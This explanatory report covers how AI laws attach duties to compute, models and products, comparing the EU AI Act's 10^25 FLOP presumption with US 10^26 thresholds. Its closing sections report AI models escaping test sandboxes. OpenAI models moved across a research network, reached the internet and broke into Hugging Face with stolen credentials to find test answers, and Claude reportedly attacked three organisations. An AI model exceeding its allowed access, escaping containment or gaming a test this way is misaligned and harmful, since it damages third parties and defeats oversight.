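# Attaching AI law to compute, chips, model weights, training stages and products

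## What a legal duty for AI can be attached to

Laws on artificial intelligence can require people and companies to test a model, report on it, guard it, or ask permission before building it. Each duty must be attached to an object that an official can identify, such as the chips, the training run, the file that training produces, the company behind the model, or the product that reaches the public. The object a legislature picks is the *anchor* of the duty. The value or event that makes the duty apply, such as a training run passing a certain size, is the *trigger*.

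A rule for a category of products works only if people can tell which products are in the category, as the Institute for Law & AI observed in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. If the definition is vague, some companies do more than the law requires, others break it unintentionally, and courts spend their time on disputes over which products it covers.

A legal duty can be attached at more than two points between the chip and the answer a user sees, but policy debate usually offers only two, models and uses. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), people who favour rules on uses want model developers to be free to experiment, while people who favour rules on models want developers to carry the burden so that everyone else can use the technology freely. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, drew a similar line between the domestic application of AI, which he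 thought broadly feasible to regulate, and development at the global frontier, where he thought the traditional tools were weak.

### From chip to output

A hypothetical language model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, first requires hardware. A chip company such as Nvidia sells the processors, which are physical goods that officials can count and stop at a border. A data-centre operator then connects thousands of processors. The operator is sometimes the AI developer itself, but often it is a cloud company that rents out the machines. That company knows who its customer is and how long the machines run, but not necessarily what they compute.

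In *Regulating the AI Frontier*, an account of expert workshops held in 2023, Toner and Fist suggested light duties for the few companies that ran the clusters developers needed for frontier models. Frontier models are the most capable models of their time, though each law that uses the term defines it differently. The companies could, for example, have to check the identity of very large customers. Toner and Fist warned that heavy duties could drive developers towards scattered or less advanced chips, which regulators would find harder to watch.

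The developer controls the next steps. In pre-training, the first and largest run, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very broad collection of data. Post-training then shapes the model's skills and behavior, for instance by rewarding answers that solve a problem. The result is a file of model weights, the final values of those 100 billion parameters. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. The developer cannot take the file back after publishing it, and has to protect it from theft if it keeps it private.

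The developer's staff will normally run the model first. They may use it to write software or to research its successor, and no customer or official need see this use. Public service begins when the developer adds an interface, standing instructions and filters, or lets other firms build products on the model. The outputs then depend on the user's requests as well as on every earlier step. Several firms may stand between developer and user, in sequence or in parallel, and according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) no single firm controls the whole chain. Putting every duty on one of them would make it answerable for things it cannot see or change.

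Lawyers have the most trouble with the boundary between a model and the system around it. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed academic papers and official documents and found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and their architecture, and that a system is a model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

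Two cases show why it matters what a legal duty attaches to. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the maker of the underlying model because parts of the application had elicited the material. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority barred ChatGPT over OpenAI's use of personal data in training. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but the data may have remained embedded in the model. The authority had acted against the service, although the problem it objected to was at least partly in the model's weights.

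### Rules for whole systems, by intended use

The EU began by regulating products. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the first draft of the AI Act, banned a few practices and reserved its main duties for "high-risk" systems. A system was high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that already needed an independent check, as some machinery and medical devices do, or if it served one of the uses listed in an annex.

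Both routes depended on the system's "intended purpose", which the Commission defined as the use the provider intends, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. What the provider wrote therefore largely determined which duties applied. EU product-safety law already worked this way, and the approach works reasonably well for a tool that ranks job applicants, because an official can read the documents, check the list and know which duties apply.

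A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose. The same weights can draft a letter, rank applicants or look for flaws in software, and the person who chooses the use is often someone the developer has never met. In November 2021 the Council of the European Union (2021), which represents the member states' governments, circulated a redraft of the proposed AI Act that treated general-purpose systems as having no intended purpose, so selling or using one would not trigger any of the Act's requirements. This was consistent with the Act's design, but it would have left the most widely usable systems outside the law until someone put them to a listed use.

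A year later large language models reached the public, and the EU "felt pressured to adapt this approach" (*AI Act for the Working Programmer*, 2024). The Council proposed a category for "general purpose AI", and the European Parliament proposed one for the "foundation model" (*The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, 2023). The final Act contains separate duties for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and fit into many different systems. Those provisions cover models, while the rest of the Act covers systems (*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, 2026). Most of the provisions on models took effect on 2 August 2025.

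The Act now has three main roles: model provider, system provider and deployer. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), model providers generally have the technical expertise and the money, system providers and deployers understand the setting where a system is used, and a firm that builds on someone else's model depends on what the model's provider chooses to tell it.

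Legislators still had to decide which general-purpose models should carry the heavier duties. These models have no single intended purpose to classify them by, so legislators looked for something they could measure.

### Counting training compute

They settled mostly on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is one step such as multiplying or adding two numbers. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* compares compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus.

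The total number of operations (FLOP) is easy to confuse with speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week.

For language models there is a standard estimate of the total:

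C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, which adds four. "Sparse" models use only some of their parameters on any given token, so N should count only those.

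The imaginary model has 10^11 parameters. Suppose its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

That is just under 10^25, the threshold above which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". The Center for Data Innovation notes that California's statute sets its threshold ten times higher. Training on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^25, just over the EU threshold. The total passes that threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens, with no observable change in the model. At full speed, which real training runs do not reach, 10,000 A100s would need almost five weeks for the smaller run.

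When Heim and Koessler wrote, there was no standard method for measuring training compute. They thought the details were not critical, because the largest training runs were growing about fourfold a year and would soon far exceed any threshold. That is fair for the leading developers, but for a developer at 9 × 10^24 operations, a 12 per cent disagreement over what to count determines whether a law with a 10^25 threshold applies.

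Some ways of making a model more capable barely register in this count, or do not register at all.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, often by someone other than its first developer. Heim and Koessler estimate that it usually uses around 1% as much compute as pre-training, though they knew of one case at 14% and a small robotics model at 200%. They also cite estimates that post-training enhancements as a group can improve a model as much as increasing its training compute five- to twentyfold would.

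Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model gains abilities that came from someone else's much larger training run, so its own training compute can be low.

Inference means running a finished model. The computation this takes, called inference compute, is not part of the training run. A model can often solve harder problems with the same weights if it has more time to work on them.

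### Proxies and their errors

Legislators use training compute as a proxy for risk because compute is easier to measure. The proxy depends on three links. More compute tends to lower a model's loss (its prediction error), lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, still call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Researchers have measured the first link well. The second is less regular, and on some tasks larger models did worse before still larger ones recovered. The third depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

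A threshold based on a proxy is over-inclusive when it catches models that pose little danger, such as a huge but harmless one. It is under-inclusive when it misses models that pose a lot of danger, such as a small one that can design pathogens. Under-inclusion was presumably why President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set the threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

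Changing the compute threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and so does adding a second condition. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes two versions of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. An early version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* likely to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size, which guarded against missing efficient but capable models. The final version covered models that used more than 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train, which guarded against including cheap models as computing prices fell.

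How much an error matters depends on what the threshold does. Some thresholds directly trigger a full set of duties or a ban on the training run. Others only select models for a closer look, and the findings decide what follows. Heim and Koessler argue for the second kind because a crude measure should have only minor, provisional consequences. They compare it to ecological risk assessment in the United States, where officials first check whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration and study the site in depth only if it does. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor had requested, likewise concluded that compute thresholds, if used at all, "may function best" as an easy first screen.

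The argument is convincing about over-inclusion, since the developer of a harmless model that crosses the line only has to do some paperwork and tests. It doesn't address under-inclusion, because a dangerous model below the line never gets the closer look. The approach also needs a second stage that people trust, and Bommasani and colleagues consider it an open question which risk evaluations are good enough.

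### Four tests for a trigger

Compute is only one possible trigger for a legal duty. Bommasani and colleagues also list the model's test results, its number of users, and properties of the developer such as head count. These triggers can be compared fairly on four points: whether they can be known before harm occurs, whether an outsider can verify them, how hard they are to avoid, and whether they keep tracking risk as the technology changes.

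A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, from the plan for the run. Test results exist only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after release. A law cannot sensibly require developers to take care over training data if they only learn two years after choosing the data that the law applies to them.

Verification is harder. Heim and Koessler point out that cloud companies can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the model's design or its data, but this requires someone who can observe what happens in the data centre. Outsiders may be unable to see how large a company's training data set is. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York as a warning that firms left to decide for themselves whether a law covers them may decide that it does not.

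The sources disagree about how easily developers can avoid a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler hold that compute resists evasion, because a developer who trains with less of it gets a weaker model. Toner and Fist expect creative accounting, and recall that when US banks had to report transactions above $10,000, many customers split large payments into smaller ones. The two claims concern different manoeuvres, since using less compute weakens the model, while relabelling one run as several has almost no effect on it. Near the threshold, even a real cut in compute does the model little harm. The developer of the imaginary model could train on 15 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, lose a little quality and no longer fall under the EU's presumption.

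A fixed compute threshold can become outdated in two ways. Better algorithms yield more capability per operation, so dangerous models fall below the threshold, and cheaper chips bring smaller firms above it. US export controls in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second, and the Clinton administration had to raise the figure repeatedly as ordinary computers caught up. Eventually the metric itself stopped making sense, and *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes the controls as "ineffective at best" for several years. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want regulators to have the power to replace the metric as well as the number. Changing the number alone takes a US agency several months to several years under the ordinary procedure, and at fourfold growth a year, the largest training runs become sixteen times larger in two years.

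## The EU's 10^25 FLOP presumption

The EU's AI Act sorts general-purpose models into two tiers, mostly by training compute. A model trained with more than about 10^23 FLOP normally counts as general-purpose, and its provider must provide documentation and disclosures. If training used more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also test it, secure it and report serious incidents.

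The Act contains only the higher figure. The lower one comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, two weeks before the duties took effect. The guidelines bind neither providers nor the EU's Court of Justice, but they matter in practice because the Commission alone enforces the rules on models and has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

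### The 10^23 test for a general-purpose model

Under the Act, a general-purpose model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission thought it impossible to list those tasks precisely, so it adopted an indicative test of whether the model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language (text or speech) or turn text into images or video.

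The 10^23 FLOP figure is based on a recital, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, which treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general. The Commission estimated that eight unnamed models of roughly that size took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The estimates did not always rise with model size. A language model with 600 million parameters came out above 10^23, while one with 3.8 billion fell below it, because the smaller model was trained on about eleven times as much text.

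The second part of the test excludes large models with narrow abilities. A weather model or chess program trained with 10^24 FLOP fails it because neither can produce language, images or video.

A provider can rebut the test's result. The European Commission gives the example of a speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP. The model passes both parts of the test, because its compute is ten times the 10^23 FLOP threshold and its output is text. But if transcribing speech is all it does competently, it is not a general-purpose model and the duties do not apply. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is still general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks.

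The European Commission, in its published answers on the guidelines, lists what the provider of a general-purpose model must do:

- keep technical documentation, covering matters such as the training process, computing resources and energy use, and hand it over when the AI Office asks (the AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models);
- give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
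- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used in training;
- appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere.

Open-source providers don't have to prepare either kind of documentation or appoint a representative if they publish the weights and make no money from the model. They must still provide the copyright policy and the training summary.

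### What crossing 10^25 means

Article 51 of the Act reserves the heavier duties for models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Once a model's cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model has these capabilities unless the provider shows otherwise.

The provider must then evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale risks to things such as public health, safety and fundamental rights. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control as examples. The provider must report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it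 runs on. Open-source models are not exempt at this level.

Providers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that choose another method must explain why it is adequate, and the European Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information and model access.

The Commission accepts that the standard for high-impact capabilities will rise as models improve, but the 10^25 FLOP threshold stays the same. In 2023, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP was among the largest. If the compute used in the largest training run grows fourfold a year, it will be 64 times greater three years later. The older model will then be far from "the most advanced", but the presumption will still cover it until its provider persuades the Commission that it should not.

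### From estimate to decision

The European Commission expects providers to estimate a model's total training compute before the large pre-training run begins. The Act assumes that they can know whether a planned model will cross the threshold, because developers reserve computing capacity well in advance. A provider whose estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most. The provider must give the amount to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how it reached that figure. A provider with a lower estimate must keep monitoring its compute during and after training, and must notify the Commission if the total crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will.

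The provider may contest the classification in the same notification. It can argue that the model will not match the most advanced models, citing benchmark results or, if the model is unfinished, forecasts of those results. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission will not accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption, because a model with good filters still poses the risks that the filters are meant to reduce. The provider can use safeguards only to meet its duties.

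Before rejecting the provider's arguments, the Commission sends a draft decision and lets the provider respond. If it then rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the legal condition. If it accepts them, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially.

The Commission can also designate models below 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, judged by criteria in an annex to the Act that include the training data, benchmark results and number of users. The duties begin when the provider learns of the designation, and after six months the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has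 new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider crossed 10^25 FLOP and failed to notify it. The duties then date back to the crossing, and the Commission may fine the provider.

In the Commission's view, regulation of a model begins at the start of its large pre-training run, although the Act's definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they reach the market. All later development by the same provider, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. Because compute from the separate stages is added together, this largely prevents a developer from presenting one large run as several small ones, as Toner and Fist worried. A different company that modifies the model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original compute.

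### What computation counts

For the 10^23 test, providers count only the computation that directly updates the model's parameters, but for the 10^25 presumption they count a cumulative total. As a general rule, the European Commission wants that total to include all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities.

| Counts towards 10^25 | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and adversarial testing |
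| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing weights that the developer starts from or merges into the model | Training the "parent" model in distillation |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments that only taught the staff something |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as reward models that score answers |
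| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

Synthetic data can decide a close case. The imaginary model from the previous section, with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, used 9 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training. Suppose its developer has it write another 4 trillion tokens of practice text, keeps the best tenth and trains on that. Writing takes about two operations per parameter per token:

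2 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 FLOP

Training on the 400 billion tokens that remain takes six:

6 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^11 = 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP

The total is now just over 10^25 FLOP, so the presumption applies. If the developer had counted only the text it kept, the total would have stayed below the threshold.

The exclusion of parent models is harder to justify under the Commission's general rule. The developer counts the computation spent generating private training data with the parent, but none of the computation used to train the parent.

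Providers can estimate the total in two ways. One is the formula from the previous section, six times the parameters times the training tokens, which requires no knowledge of the hardware. The other starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips and L is the time they run, in seconds. H is each chip's theoretical peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is the share of that peak the chips actually reach. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 2.592 million seconds. Each has a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, about that of Nvidia's H100, and reaches 40 per cent of it on average:

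10^4 × 2.592 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP

The training run passes 10^25 FLOP on its twenty-ninth day. At 38 per cent utilisation, the same chips would perform 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP in the same month, which is below the threshold.

Small errors can change the result, and the Commission allows fairly large ones. Providers may use any method that they judge accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report, provided they document their assumptions. For companies close to the threshold, this margin in effect turns it into a range: a developer could report 8 × 10^24 in good faith for a model that really used 1.04 × 10^25.

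The Commission also depends on what providers declare. In an open letter, three civil-society organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify such claims, including those about compute (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### The 2024 argument over compute

Two papers from 2024 set out the main positions on whether a compute figure should have this role. Both came before the EU's duties on models and before the "reasoning" models released from late 2024, which get much of their performance from computation done when they are used.

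Heim and Koessler argue for compute as an initial filter largely by comparing it with the alternatives. Capability tests are closer to what regulators care about, but they take skilled work, and a regulator can't run them on every model. Training compute is easy to calculate, so a regulator can apply the threshold to every developer and reserve capability tests for the few models above it. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares most small firms and university groups without a separate exemption.

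The EU threshold is only partly a filter for choosing which models to review more closely. A provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP takes on all the systemic-risk duties at once, and the review that might lift them comes afterwards. But the first of those duties is to evaluate the model, and the provider can fit its safeguards to the results.

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at the AI company Cohere, argued that the link between compute and risk is too unstable to justify a fixed threshold. Hooker pointed to small models that had overtaken much larger ones within a year or two. Llama 3 8B, released in 2024 with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, released in 2023 with 180 billion. Llama 3 8B was trained on much more data, but by the standard formula its training still took only about a fifth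 as much compute. Better data and the use of outside tools had also improved performance with little extra training compute. Hooker added that specific abilities are hard to predict from compute, so nobody could say what was special about 10^25.

These examples are good evidence against leaving a compute threshold unchanged for years. They are weaker evidence against using compute to compare models of the same generation, since developers who know the same techniques usually get a better model from a larger training run. Hooker's paper also kept a role for compute. It proposed thresholds that move with the distribution of current models, for instance by covering only the top few per cent, and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

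Defenders of the EU rule can reply that the Act already provides for both kinds of error. A provider can rebut the presumption for a large but unremarkable model, and the Commission can designate a small but dangerous one. Rebuttal seems likely to work reasonably well, because the provider has a strong incentive to seek it. Designation depends on officials or the scientific panel noticing a model that no one was required to report to them.

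Article 51 also lets the Commission adjust the threshold, or add benchmarks and other indicators, through a delegated act, which amends limited parts of an EU law without a new legislative procedure. Parliament and the Council can still veto it. This power answers much of Hooker's complaint about fixed numbers, provided the Commission uses it, but it leaves open whether the threshold should rise or fall. The Commission would have to raise it as training runs grow to keep tracking "the most advanced models", as the Act's definition requires, but lower it as algorithms improve to keep tracking a fixed level of danger. No single compute figure can do both, so the Commission has good reason to add capability measures as well.

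### The rule in late 2026

The European Commission's explanation of the rules still gave the threshold as 10^25 FLOP in April 2026, and no amendment was known by early December. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, had identified more than 30 models above the threshold by June 2025, and the total is certainly higher now. Its count relies partly on its own estimates because many developers do not publish their compute.

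The Commission could not enforce these duties during the first year they applied. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require safeguards and order a model off the market. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

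The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. The tiers thus helped at least to decide whom to ask about what. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked some leading developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a request can expect a second request and then a fine.

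The Commission then turned to a series of security incidents. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had reported that Claude reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October it demanded information from both companies about the attacks (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). By late November, Uuk noted, it had also asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

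By 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission itself confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The reported questions are about when the Act applies, not about a disputed compute figure. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, since it exempts research. Stanciuc wrote that Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That reading fits the Commission's position that a provider must assess systemic risk from the pre-training run onward,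 but only the Court of Justice, not the guidelines, can give an authoritative answer.

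## The US 10^26 FLOP line and the move to lower it

American lawmakers have mostly chosen a threshold ten times higher than the EU's. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the figure of 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, and California, New York and Illinois have since written it into law. A bill introduced in California on 7 December 2026 would lower that state's threshold to 10^25.

The imaginary model with 100 billion parameters would need about 167 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP. The cluster of 10,000 chips that passes the EU threshold on its twenty-ninth day would have to run for more than nine months to get there.

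| Text | Models covered | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Over 10^26 operations, or over 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training costs | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations | Enacted; amended March 2026 |
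| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 operations | Enacted |
| California AB 1 | Over 10^25 operations | Introduced 7 December 2026 |

### A reporting line becomes a safety law

Under the executive order, a company that crossed the line had to report to the federal government but did not need permission to train or release anything. It had to describe its training plans, say who held the weights and how it protected them, and hand over the results of adversarial tests. The figures were provisional and applied only until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions. It had not finished them when President Trump revoked the order.

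No model on the market had crossed 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed the order, according to the Center for Data Innovation, which finds no strong technical basis for the figure. Grok 3 was the first to cross it, in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked. A threshold above every existing model made some sense for an order meant to give officials notice of the next generation. It is harder to defend as a permanent boundary between dangerous and harmless models, and state legislators soon attached heavier duties to it.

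The first attempt was SB 1047, by the Californian state senator Scott Wiener. According to Mission Local, developers would have had to determine whether their models could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year, keep the ability to shut a model down, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the bill also put obligations on compute providers and auditors.

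SB 1047 added a cost test to the compute test, and the two could come apart. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or 1.44 × 10^18 in an hour, and renting it costs $2 an hour:

10^26 / (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

69 million × $2 ≈ $139 million

A model trained with just over 10^26 FLOP would meet both of the bill's tests. If the price of a chip-hour fell to $1.40, the same run would cost about $97 million, and the bill would no longer cover the model.

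A California Assembly paper defended the $100 million floor as a protection for startups and noted that only the Legislature could change it. The bill's text, in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, let a state agency change the compute figure by regulation, and kept the original definition in place if the agency had not acted by 2027. As computing became cheaper, the fixed dollar amount would have increasingly determined which models the bill covered. The agency could have lowered the compute figure to cover efficient models, but those costing less than the floor would still have been exempt.

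Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he argued that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

Defenders of thresholds answer that a law can start with the largest models, where new abilities are most likely to appear first, without assuming the rest will always be safe. The Legislature took this position in the findings of SB 53, the law that followed. According to the text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may later pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

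Newsom was right that a size threshold misses small dangerous models. But that is a reason to add rules for such models. SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the 10^26 figure and added none. It changed the duties instead, mainly requiring companies to disclose what they are doing. This makes a false sense of security less of a worry, because officials can learn from the disclosures where the law falls short. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), describes SB 53 as a way of generating evidence for later policy.

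### SB 53 and the states that copied it

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Including reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards successful answers, matters because developers now spend much more on it than they did in 2023. The statute lacks detailed guidance on synthetic data like the European Commission's, so two developers could count the same project differently.

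The US threshold also lacks the EU's two mechanisms for correcting misclassifications. A developer above 10^26 FLOP cannot get an exemption by showing that its model is unremarkable, and officials cannot designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

A developer whose model crosses the threshold must publish basic information about the model on release, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. The law bars retaliation against employees who disclose serious dangers. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and, according to the California Legislature's digest of the law, send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their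 models internally. The attorney general can seek civil penalties.

Legislators narrowed SB 53 before it passed to meet opponents' concerns. According to the California Assembly's analysis, they dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, and removed the attorney general's power to change by regulation which developers the law covered. The law still requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, which the Governor of California (2025) presented as how the law would stay responsive. The department can recommend a new compute threshold, but only the Legislature can adopt one, whereas the European Commission can change its own threshold by delegated act.

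New York's RAISE Act originally combined a similar compute threshold with a $100 million floor on compute costs, and also covered distilled models, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language. The change widened the law by removing the cost floor and narrowed it by removing the distillation clause. Illinois adopted the same threshold in SB 315.

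AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They differ in some details; New York, for instance, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, according to CSIS. Because the laws share a definition, developers need only one calculation to determine whether a model is covered in all three states. But if 10^26 is the wrong number, three legislatures have to correct it.

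### Which models cross 10^26

Until late 2026, critics worried mainly that the threshold would soon cover too many models. Legislators had intended it for a handful of systems, but the Center for Data Innovation cites Epoch AI projections of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. On those projections, developers of fairly ordinary models would eventually have to write risk reports and maintain compliance programmes designed for the most capable ones.

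In December 2026 Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, and that some of those had advanced the frontier. If so, a law aimed at frontier models was missing some of them less than a year after it took effect.

McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and did not explain the counting method, which limits the statement as evidence. A model's pre-training compute alone could fall below 10^26 FLOP while its total under SB 53, which includes reinforcement learning, exceeds that line. "Most Claude models" also includes the smaller and cheaper ones, which nobody expected to cross the line. The more important claim is that some models below the line advanced the frontier, and outsiders would most need totals to check it. Anthropic also has an interest in the question because it has been pressing for a federal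 law on frontier models.

The claim is still plausible, because better algorithms and more computation at the time of use can improve a model without adding to the computation used to train it.

Epoch's projections and McCandlish's statement can both be correct, because cheaper chips can push some models' training compute above a fixed threshold while better methods keep other models below it. The threshold would then cover a mediocre model trained inefficiently but miss a better one trained with less compute.

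Under SB 53, one model above 10^26 FLOP is enough to make a company such as Anthropic a frontier developer, and the duties that attach to the company then apply even if a new model falls below the line. But the new model is not itself a frontier model, so the company does not have to publish the usual information when releasing it. The law's definitions of critical safety incidents also refer to frontier models. A developer that had never crossed the line would have no duties under the law, however capable its models.

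### The Hugging Face incident

The first serious test of SB 53 depended on a different threshold. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could hack, and had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them. The models ran in an isolated environment connected to the outside only through an internal service for fetching software packages. According to OpenAI's account, as reported by KQED, they found an unknown flaw in that service, moved between machines on OpenAI's research network and reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke into its servers using stolen credentials.

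The models carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to a Politico report quoted in the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Mission Local reported that about 700 agents, or running copies of the models, took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

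At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, referring to the severity of the incident. The Assembly's background paper summarised reportable incidents as those that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. KQED added that the law excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running. But Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether the law required a report of this or any other incident in the past year.

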